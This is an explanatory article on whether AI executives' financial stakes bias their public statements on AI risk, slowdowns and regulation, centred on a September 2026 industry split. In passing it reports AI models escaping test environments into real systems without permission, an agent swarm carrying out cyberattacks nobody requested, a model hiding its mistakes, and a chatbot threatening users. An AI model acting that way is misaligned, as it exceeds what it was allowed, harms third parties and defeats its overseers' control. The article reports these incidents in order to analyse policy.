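# AI executives' financial stakes and their public statements on AI risk and regulation

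## The dispute over slowing AI and the terms used to discuss bias

The people who run AI companies and the firms that supply them with chips and data centres stand to gain or lose fortunes depending on how fast AI develops and how strictly governments regulate it. They are also among the most quoted voices on catastrophic risk, the chance that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. Critics have asked for years whether these financial stakes influence what they say. Some think the stakes lead executives to play down the danger, while others think they lead executives to play it up. The question gained practical importance in September 2026, when the heads of the leading companies publicly disagreed about whether to slow AI development.

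### The split of September 2026

The argument had built up over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the frontier labs that train the most capable AI models, announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to create ways to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the letter, Semafor reported, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he was surprised that the public discussion was so full of doom. The signatories conceded that competitive pressure kept any single lab from slowing down. As Axios explained in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows alone risks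 losing to the rest.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

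Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a deliberate slowdown in how fast companies improve the most capable models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more skilled swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

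Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving outside evaluators this access. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting model training.

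Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, the founder of the lab xAI, reposted the essay and wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chairman of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*).

On 13 September, two days before the essay came out, President Donald Trump dismissed fears of extinction, telling reporters at his golf resort in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). On 15 September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told a San Francisco conference that AI needed no new laws. He spoke on the same stage where Amodei had just argued for slowing down (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any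 new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Zuckerberg also declined to join, saying that each lab already had the incentive and the ability to train its models safely.

Dividing the dispute into two camps simplifies it. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" and liked the idea of embedded evaluators, but he objected to a handful of companies controlling the process.

### What the companies sell, and what each proposal would ask of them

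Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, and OpenAI sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. In September, both companies were preparing to offer shares to the public. Musk's xAI makes the Grok models, and Google DeepMind builds the Gemini models for Google. Nvidia sells the processors on which much of the industry trains and runs its models. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) describes it as the world's largest chipmaker. Trump runs no AI company, but he promised to support data centres and compared them to oil when he phoned in to the All-In Summit, a technology conference where Huang was speaking.

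An executive can easily want a slowdown without a safety law, or the reverse, though people often talk about them as one proposal. A slowdown would require a lab to leave more time before each stronger model and spend that time on safety work while outsiders checked it. Altman wrote that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe to use) have "significant costs", but he thought pacing was worth them. Competitors who agree among themselves to go slower may also break competition law, so Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver.

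A safety law need not limit how fast labs develop AI. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said what the company wanted in a federal law, which included common tests, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents. Hassabis had proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, and expected that the industry would probably have to pay for it. Under either scheme, a lab would have to allow outside scrutiny and file reports, but it could still train its next model as fast as it liked, provided the model passed the tests.

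Amodei's three steps and Lehane's list both apply to frontier labs and governments, so neither proposal would require much of Nvidia directly. A slowdown could still affect Nvidia's sales, because labs that train more slowly may buy fewer chips or buy them later. Huang's position is therefore simpler than that of the lab chiefs, who would bear the cost of complying with a slowdown but might also benefit if it held back their rivals.

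### The charge of having something to gain

Each camp questioned the other's motives, but on different grounds. The sharpest accusations about money targeted Anthropic and came from both inside and outside the industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom. But he observed that Amodei's company was winning that race, had made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing a share sale in which it would boast of a $30 trillion market. Amodei had anticipated such criticism. He wrote in his essay that Anthropic's work on risk and support for regulation had drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

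Huang and Trump spoke more of bad faith than of profit. According to *Jensen Huang Speaks Out* (Long Yue, 2026), a Chinese-language report for the financial site Wallstreetcn, Huang said at the All-In Summit that certain people had weaponized the idea of self-improving AI to suggest that the technology would spiral out of control. Trump called the whole matter a hoax and said that some opponents of data centres were working for people who did not want the United States to succeed.

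Accusations in the other direction were mostly general. Amodei blamed "commercial incentives" for making the risks worse, a phrase that applies to Anthropic as much as to Nvidia. In a January 2026 essay, he had described the trillions of dollars at stake in AI as a "trap". Quartz reported the remark and added that the essay also read as a positioning statement for Anthropic, so critics can cite it as evidence of Amodei's own commercial motives.

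### Conflict of interest

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private gain could sway a judgement that others rely on. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict of interest as soon as she is assigned the company's case. Even if she rules exactly as a judge without shares would have, the conflict still existed, and the people in the courtroom had good reason to want to know about it.

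Share registers and job titles are enough to establish that someone has a conflict of interest, but not that it swayed them. Showing that requires estimating what the person would have said without the stake, which nobody can observe directly. Much of the public argument in September inferred influence from the conflict alone.

By this definition, Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis, Huang and Zuckerberg all have a conflict of interest over a slowdown. It is fair to point this out about any of them, but it can't settle which side is right, because people on both sides have such a conflict. A conflict also doesn't make a claim false. Whether AI agents could take over the internet within a year, and whether that forecast has a scientific basis, doesn't depend on the value of Anthropic's shares or on Nvidia's sales.

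The executives differ in financial exposure, which is how much a person's or company's wealth would change if AI grew more slowly or if governments regulated it more strictly. That change can be a gain or a loss. The same executive may lose from a rule that applies only to his own company and gain from one that applies to everyone.

### How a stake and an opinion come to match

Suppose an executive's opinion does line up with his exposure. Three quite different processes could have produced the match.

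Motivated reasoning means judging evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants, while believing oneself fair. A lab chief might receive two safety tests of a new model in the same week. One shows no problems, and he accepts it after reading the summary. The other shows that the model hid its mistakes, so he asks for the raw data, questions the set-up and orders a second run. Each request is reasonable, but he is biased because he makes them only about the unwelcome result. He believes he is being fair, so he would be offended if a colleague pointed this out.

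Strategic speech means saying what serves one's interest, whether or not one believes it. For example, an executive might tell a legislature that AI models will soon help terrorists and that only companies with large safety teams should be licensed to train them. This is strategic speech if he says it because the licence would shut out smaller competitors, even if he believes the warning or has never given it much thought. Strategic speech is broader than lying because a speaker can believe every word and still choose what to say, when and to whom for profit.

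In a selection effect, stake and opinion are linked because people who already hold the opinion take the job or buy the shares. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI in 2021 to start the company, which has since presented itself as the more safety-minded lab. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016. If so, his shares in Anthropic can't have caused his concern, though they could still affect what he now proposes to do about it. The same sorting presumably happens at Nvidia, since a person who expected advanced AI to kill everyone would not want to sell more of the chips it runs on. Departures such as Coxon's have the same effect.

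| | Does the speaker believe it? | Which came first? | What would happen if the stake disappeared? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated reasoning | Yes | The stake | The belief might drift, probably slowly |
| Strategic speech | Perhaps, perhaps not | The stake | The public statements could change at once |
| Selection effect | Yes | The opinion | Very little |

Several kinds of bias can affect the same person. Someone can join a lab out of conviction, acquire shares, start to accept evidence that favors the lab a little too readily, and then let the communications team choose which convictions to make public before a share sale. An executive may also be unbiased, and have drawn the right conclusion from the evidence while happening to own stock that rises if people agree with him.

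### Three views and the questions that divide them

One view is that money leads AI executives to play down the danger, because people who profit from fast development have reason to consider it safe. A second view is that money leads them to play up the danger, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful and rules based on that fear may favour the leading companies. This second view predates the September dispute. When an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development in March 2023, the linguist Emily Bender criticised it as hype that helped the people building AI to sell it, Fortune (2023) reported. A third view is that the executives mostly mean what they say, and that their opinions match their financial stakes largely because of selection.

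A reader can consistently apply different views to different executives, for example that Huang plays down the danger, Altman exaggerates it and Hassabis says what he thinks. It would be less consistent to infer bias from an opponent's shareholding but excuse the same shareholding in an ally. The views differ on four questions of fact.

If slowing down would badly hurt the labs commercially, then the lab chiefs who ask for it are speaking against their own interest, and the second view is much weaker. If a slowdown would mainly preserve the current leaders' advantage, they seem to give up little by asking for it. Which is true probably depends on who else slows down. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Readers will take that as reassurance to rivals or as an admission that the labs would give up little,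 depending on how sympathetic they are to him.

The first two views can both rely on motivated reasoning, but only if financial stakes change people's sincere judgement enough to matter on a question this large. If money seldom has that effect, anyone who still suspects the executives has to accuse them of strategic speech, which is a more serious charge and needs stronger evidence.

Executives' statements can be compared with what their companies do. Companies lobby, pay for election campaigns and order computing power years ahead, all of which costs more than a post on X. Outsiders can also check some of the promises made in September, for example by finding out whether evaluators have desks and passes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

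Comparing what executives tell different audiences can help show whether they are sincere. A strategic speaker has reason to tell investors one thing and legislators another, while a sincere speaker, even a biased one, has much less. Changes over time are harder to interpret. Dina (2026) pointed out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that Huang's position hardened between August and September, and Amodei now wants a kind of slowdown that he says made little sense in 2023. Each may have followed his interests or learned something in between.

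## The view that money leads executives to play down the danger

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and spent about a decade at Google. He left in 2023, partly to speak more freely about AI's risks, according to his interviewer in *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, an episode of the One Decision podcast. In that interview, quoted by Kumar (2025) in *The people who control AI are oligarchs*, Hinton said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". He made an exception for Demis Hassabis, who he thinks understands the risks and wants to do something about them.

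Hinton is accusing these people of speaking strategically, since he thinks they know more than they admit. Fortune reported a milder remark of his, that the endgame of AI is not top of mind for researchers and tech companies, which suggests inattention rather than concealment. People who believe that money leads executives to play down the danger may hold either version, because their main argument concerns incentives and would apply to an executive of ordinary character.

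### Who profits from speed and who pays for a catastrophe

An externality is a cost that falls on people who neither chose the activity nor profit from it. AI already has some small, measurable externalities. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) cite a utility in Ohio that told households to expect a $27 increase in their electricity bills in June 2025, partly because data centres had raised demand. They also count catastrophic risk as an externality. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) feared that without strict rules companies would cut corners on safety and leave society "to deal with the consequences".

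As an invented example of how large the gap can be, suppose a lab can release a powerful model now or spend another year making it safer. Releasing it now would earn the shareholders an extra $10 billion but add a small chance of a disaster that would cost the world $200 trillion. The lab is worth $500 billion, and its chief executive owns 2% of it.

| | Gain from releasing now | Loss in a disaster | Expected loss if the added risk is 1 in 1,000 | Risk at which gain and expected loss are equal |
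| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The executive | $200 million | $10 billion | $10 million | 1 in 50 |
| All shareholders | $10 billion | $500 billion | $500 million | 1 in 50 |
| The world | $10 billion | $200 trillion | $200 billion | 1 in 20,000 |

Shareholders can lose only their shares, so the remaining $199.5 trillion falls on other people. The executive comes out ahead at any added risk below 1 in 50, which is 400 times the risk at which the world starts to lose. The table is a little unfair to him because it leaves out customers and patients who would benefit from having the model a year sooner. If they gained another $90 billion, the world could accept a risk of 1 in 2,000, and the executive would still accept 40 times that risk.

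Timing widens the gap, because the profit arrives this year and the executive may have sold his shares long before anything goes wrong. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) adds that future generations cannot penalise a company for harming them, and predicts that AI companies will therefore spend too little on preventing such harm.

One objection is that a catastrophe would kill the executive too. At a risk of 1 in 1,000, his shares still leave him $190 million ahead, so he would refuse only if he valued his life, and everything else he would lose, at more than $190 billion. At 1 in 100 the figure falls to $10 billion, and plenty of rich people might value their lives that highly. So the simple externality argument works best for small risks. Someone who believes the danger is 10% or more, as many who warn about AI do, needs another explanation for why a selfish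 executive would not stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two labs racing to build artificial general intelligence, a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. The lab that goes first wins the prize, but everyone runs the same risk of catastrophe whichever lab that is. The risk therefore cancels out when a lab compares going first with waiting, which leaves only the prize. Tan calls the conditions under which rational labs deploy, even though the expected result is negative once they count the risk, the "suicide region". He finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

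His result depends on the race already being under way and the winner taking nearly everything. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2025 with a model in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first.

In Tan's account, developers fully believe in the danger and race anyway. If Tan is right, a lab's decision to keep building is poor evidence that its chief executive has persuaded himself not to worry. The reason to play down the danger would be to avert government action. Tan finds that either making developers liable for the damage or making the winner share the prize could close the suicide region, and Faivre and Cen favour taxes that make companies pay for the harm they cause. Legislators are unlikely to adopt such measures unless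 they take the danger seriously, so an executive whose company would have to pay has a reason to reassure them.

### Lessons from tobacco and oil

In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group, published a booklet in which it minimised climate risks and predicted that fossil fuels would continue to expand. Six months earlier John Laurmann, a Stanford University engineer, had warned the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the episode as a lesson for AI. It argues that the fossil fuel industry knew more than it told the public, and that outside assessment of the risks might have rewarded the more responsible companies.

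In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write that tobacco and asbestos companies concealed research on the harms of their products for decades, and they expect much the same from companies that make social media, search engines and AI. A company can publish only the internal studies that make it look good, choose academic partners who suit it, or make independent research difficult. Lenient disclosure rules in technology research make this influence harder to detect, because readers often can't tell who paid for a study.

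*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the fullest account of the comparison. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. A threatened industry promotes biased science that casts doubt on the harm, then tells the press and politicians that nobody knows enough to act. The demand for more evidence is effective because it sounds reasonable. The paper illustrates this with three unlabelled quotations and leaves readers to guess which are about AI. They come from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter by members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill.

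The resemblance is real, but it proves less than it seems to because the alarm was justified in all four disputes on the list. People who doubted false alarms would have asked for evidence in much the same words, but nobody collects their quotations.

Not everyone who asks for evidence about AI has money at stake, either. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants lawmakers to wait until they understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. But they also quote California's governor and two Princeton researchers, and they warn against treating this coalition as one-dimensional.

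Their most specific finding is that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with seventeen authors, did not disclose five authors' ties to for-profit companies. The article argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", without saying which.

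That is a conflict of interest, and readers should have known about it, but the other twelve authors signed the same text. On the other side of the argument, the warning by Bengio and colleagues also had several authors with companies or posts in the industry, including an adviser to Google DeepMind, but they listed those ties at the end of the paper. One of them, Dawn Song, also signed the article that Casper and colleagues criticise, so a person can evidently believe both that AI may be extremely dangerous and that strict laws need strong evidence.

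Casper and colleagues suggest a way to tell a sincere request for evidence from a delaying tactic. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how the developer does it, for example by requiring it to register large models, assess their risks and report incidents. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a bad reason to postpone a process rule, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

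OpenAI's stated position does fairly well by this test, since the federal law that Lehane described in September would include independent assessment and incident reporting. Huang does worse because he wants no new laws at all, so he would have to explain how existing laws would reveal a hidden danger. An executive might also oppose process rules because he fears that their findings will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that lawmakers would then have been persuaded by the information.

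The other familiar response to a proposed rule is to warn about lost innovation or about China. In their 2024 letter, members of Congress raised American competitiveness. Tan cites policy analysts who treat rigorous safety testing as a burden the United States can't accept while it competes with China. Such claims suit the companies, but some of them may be true. A rule that delays a useful medical product harms patients even if the person pointing this out sells the product. Tan's model also partly supports the argument about China, because a player who waits gains no safety if its rival goes ahead anyway. But the model supports a rule that binds both sides, and an executive who cites China as a reason for having no rule leaves out that conclusion.

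### How often companies use these arguments

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue the industry's tactics in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Seven experts met weekly for about ten months to discuss news reports, and the team eventually listed 27 "mechanisms of capture" in five categories. Besides lobbying and bribery, these include softer methods such as paying for research and playing down harms.

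The team then applied the list to 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared in a private forum. The other 75 came from a search for coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, between late 2023 and early 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters reports, narrowed them to 181 by title and relevance, and sampled 75.

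Two people read each article separately and marked the mechanisms they saw. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any label they couldn't agree on. This left 249 instances, and only 11 of the 100 articles contained none.

The most frequent categories were attempts to shape public debate and what the team calls "elusion of law", where companies disregard laws on privacy, copyright, competition or labour, or interpret them in contentious ways. The team also found companies and officials justifying such conduct in 49 articles. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles. Complaints about red tape came next with 15%, followed by appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in an AI race.

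These figures describe the arguments that reach the news. They can't show how much of the industry's conduct amounts to capture, because the team chose articles about AI regulation, and the first 25 came from a collection that people had assembled with capture in mind. Lobbying turned up in 40% of that first group and in 3% of the Reuters sample, so the choice of articles mattered a great deal. The labels were also hard to apply. Before conferring, the two readers chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

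A more basic limitation is that the coding's total doesn't isolate statements that play down catastrophic risk. The list counts "undermining risks" as capture, but also "hyping technologies" and "ethics washing", which means posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. An executive who calls AI harmless and one who warns of its enormous power can both be included in the total. Most of the laws at issue also had nothing to do with catastrophe. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about cause and effect, and their method couldn't support one. Marking the sentence "this rule would slow innovation" records that a company said it, but doesn't show whether the company would have said it with nothing to lose, or whether it was correct.

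### What employees said in 2024

A company can also play down a danger by saying nothing. In February 2023, Microsoft's new assistant, Bing Chat, sent some users aggressive and threatening messages. According to Casper and colleagues, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of 4 June 2024, complained mainly about silence at AI companies. Time counted thirteen signatories, eleven of them current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. The signatories wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". They said the companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and where their safeguards were weak, but had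 only weak obligations to tell governments. They added that the employees who could have told the public had signed confidentiality agreements.

They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by blocking financial benefits they had already earned
- to set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation
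- to let staff criticise openly, provided that they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed

The first demand reflected the experience of Daniel Kokotajlo, a signatory who had refused to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI when he left. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, writes that this could have cost him $2 million in shares. This case links money to speech much more directly than a count of news articles does, because the company made the shares conditional on silence. But the arrangement applied to departing employees. It shows what OpenAI wanted them to keep quiet about, but is little evidence of what its chief executive believed.

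The letter's signatories also wrote that AI companies had themselves acknowledged the risks, up to and including extinction. They complained that the companies kept the details to themselves, not that they denied the danger.

Alexander repeats a story from *The New Yorker* that fits Hinton's milder charge. In 2017 Page Hedley, OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, gave executives a presentation on how to avoid a catastrophic arms race between labs. As Hedley remembers it, the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one man's recollection nine years later. If it is accurate, Brockman didn't dispute the danger but found raising money and winning more pressing.

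### Why some of the labs now issue warnings

The view that money leads executives to play down the danger doesn't fit the heads of the leading labs well. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and in September 2026 they supported a slowdown. It is hard to imagine the heads of three tobacco companies doing the equivalent in 1965. Huang and Zuckerberg fit the view much better. *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%.

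One reply from people who hold this view is that a general warning loses a company little money, and that executives still play down whatever might lead to a costly rule. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) records the criticism that talk of extinction lets companies appear to call for regulation while the AI they already sell escapes it. This may be true of some companies, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements in the summer of 2026 that their own models had broken out of test environments.

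Another reply is that the labs are trying to choose their own regulator. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). On this reading, the executives have stopped playing down the danger but understate the need for anyone else to take charge of it. Amodei's offer to admit outside evaluators counts somewhat against this, though the labs will have a say in who the evaluators are and what they may publish.

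The best reply probably comes from the race, since an executive in Tan's model can believe every word of his own warning and still build the next system. *The Adolescence of Technology*, the January 2026 essay in which Amodei called the money in AI a trap, describes "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". Critics can point to the word "inevitable", which excuses a company that means to carry on. But critics who make this reply give up part of the original claim, because they concede that the lab chiefs describe the danger honestly and argue instead that money affects what they do about it.

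These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the view, that money makes an executive sound less alarmed than he would without it, even if he still sounds alarmed. Alexander, who thinks the warnings are sincere, notes that of the three researchers often called the godfathers of deep learning, Hinton and Bengio warn of catastrophe and have no major AI company behind them, while Yann LeCun runs one worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. This seems to support the weaker version, but three people are far too few to establish a pattern, and a selection effect would produce the same one.

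## The view that money leads executives to play up the danger

The labs' warnings are the main evidence for the view that money leads executives to play up the danger, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that it leads them to reassure the public. David Sacks, a former White House AI official who now leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, responded on social media to Amodei's essay. "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic," he wrote, and he called the proposal regulatory capture, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026).

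Sacks had already made this charge in October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that hurt start-ups. This time he also said that companies that think superintelligence is too dangerous could simply agree not to build it, Jeong Seung-pil (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24.

Huang had accused Amodei of something similar in June 2025, when he said that Amodei considered AI so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an outrageous lie. Sacks and Huang both have a conflict of interest, since Sacks is a venture capitalist with technology holdings and Huang's company could lose sales in a slowdown. The article attacking Amodei's motives in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, also praises China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and objects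 to his support for limits on chip exports to China.

Other accusers have no obvious money at stake, and they disagree about what should be done. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a column for the conservative Washington Examiner, Carney (2026) thinks "capture" is the wrong word because big business created the regulations. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, campaigns against the harm that automated systems already do, so it competes with warnings of extinction for politicians' attention.

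These critics describe four ways a company could profit from alarm about AI. Each rests on different facts, so the critics could be right about one and wrong about another.

### Warnings as advertising

Customers can't easily judge how capable a model is, and every lab boasts about its own. A warning may persuade them where a boast does not, because it sounds like a reluctant admission. They may assume that a model capable of taking over the internet can also process an insurance claim. Coulter (2026), in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*, makes the general charge that AI companies benefit from AI alarmism.

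Critics can point to an early example in GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version for fear of misuse, which brought the model worldwide press coverage. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence that people had misused the smaller versions. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, which is consistent with either a publicity stunt or honest caution about something new.

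The warnings of September 2026 had a larger potential audience, including prospective investors, because Anthropic was about to sell shares. Global Times cites a Reuters report that the company hoped to raise $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and notes that Amodei's essay appeared a day after those plans became public. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that Anthropic could use talk of a slowdown to present weaker revenue growth as "responsible leadership".

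The coincidence of dates is weak evidence, because a company preparing a share sale takes some newsworthy step towards it every few weeks, so almost any essay would have appeared close to one. If alarm raised the price of AI shares, September would have been a good time to sell, but OpenAI said it would postpone its own listing until the following year for safety reasons. Jeong adds that, according to the New York Times, OpenAI was already considering a delay in June because of its valuation, so the safety explanation deserves some suspicion too.

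Advertising explains some warnings much better than others. A bank might well be impressed by a model that finds security holes nobody else has found, but it would be less keen on one that behaved like OpenAI's swarm. When Amodei described the swarm's attacks, he was talking about a competitor's product, so the warning may even have helped Anthropic's sales. But OpenAI had also announced that its own models had broken out of test environments, which seems unlikely to have increased their sales.

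Nvidia is another difficulty for the advertising argument. If frightening people about AI sold AI, it would also sell the chips that AI runs on, and Huang would have a reason to join in. Instead he puts the chance of doomsday at zero. A defender of the argument could plausibly reply that a slowdown would cost Nvidia more than the publicity would bring in. But the same calculation then applies to the labs, which would also have to obey whatever laws the fear produced.

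### Rules that cost rivals more

In 1983, Steven Salop and David Scheffman analysed a strategy that economists call "raising rivals' costs". A company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure hurts its competitors more. The competitors then have to raise their prices or close, and some of their customers move to the company that could afford the expense.

Fixed costs are the simplest case. Suppose a law makes every language model developer, whatever its size, pay $10 million a year for outside tests, security and lawyers, and that two firms each keep a tenth of their revenue as profit.

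| | Large firm | Small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Cost of complying | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 50% |
| Result after the law | $1.99 billion profit | $8 million loss |

The expense would be minor for the large firm, but the small one would have to close or find someone to pay for its losses. Suppose ten such small firms close and all their customers, worth $200 million a year, go to the large firm. At the same profit margin, the large firm would earn an extra $20 million. Its chief executive could truthfully tell a legislature that he was volunteering for a $10 million burden, but the law would leave the firm $10 million better off.

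In 2018, when Congress was considering rules for social media, Zuckerberg acknowledged that a large company like Facebook had the resources to follow more rules, while a small company getting started might find it harder. The libertarian magazine Reason recalled his remark in June 2026. Liu Dian of Fudan University made the same point about AI to Global Times, saying that established companies could absorb the costs of safety tests, outside audits and compliance work.

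A licensing requirement can be a higher barrier than any fee, because the regulator may never grant a licence. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines and in 40 years never approved a new major long-distance airline (then called a trunk carrier).

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 why such rules often have respectable supporters, using the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from them because their legal competitors had to close for the day. A politician could do what the bootleggers wanted and justify it with the Baptists' moral arguments.

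Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely believed that AI threatened humanity as the Baptists, and chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software, as the bootleggers. Andreessen has a financial interest too, because his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in start-ups that such rules might burden.

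Yandle's story doesn't imply that the Baptists were wrong about Sunday drinking. It also fits AI imperfectly, because his Baptists and bootleggers were different people who happened to want the same law, whereas critics suspect Amodei of being both. A person can be both, so the fact that Amodei stands to gain doesn't show whether he is sincere or cynical.

Whether a rule raises rivals' costs depends mostly on whom it covers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which Anthropic endorsed, applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and whose models exceed a threshold of computing power. In the invented example, a rule with similar limits would exempt all ten small firms. They would stay open and keep their customers, and the large firm would be $10 million poorer. So a lab that asks for rules that spare small companies would gain little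 or no profit through this mechanism.

Thresholds only partly answer the argument. A challenger that grows past the threshold takes on the full cost at once, and incumbents have most reason to fear companies of that size. A threshold based on computing power alone would also cover more companies every year as computing gets cheaper.

Developers of large open-weight models have a more serious problem. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or take it back. If a rule required developers to monitor misuse, or to withdraw a model found to be dangerous, Anthropic could comply at some expense, but open-weight developers couldn't comply at all. The suspicion of self-interest is strongest here, but so is the safety argument, because a dangerous model that nobody can withdraw is what a regulator would worry about.

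A company's size also doesn't reliably predict whether it will ask for regulation. Meta could afford to comply as easily as any lab, and Zuckerberg himself explained in 2018 how regulation can favor large companies, but he declined to support the slowdown in September 2026.

### The slowdown as a cartel

The cartel argument is that the leading labs could gain by agreeing to spend less on training, even if they had no small competitors. Training new models is very expensive, and labs do much of it to keep up with each other. Suppose two labs each spend $10 billion a year on training. If only one cuts this to $6 billion, its models fall behind and its customers leave. If both cut it together, neither gains on the other, and each saves $4 billion. As Jeong describes it, training costs fall while revenue from existing products continues, which helps most when a company is about to go public.

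This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Axios used to explain why no lab will slow down alone for the sake of safety. A lab chief who cares only about safety and one who cares only about profit would both want rival labs to slow down along with their own, so wanting a joint slowdown is not evidence of either motive.

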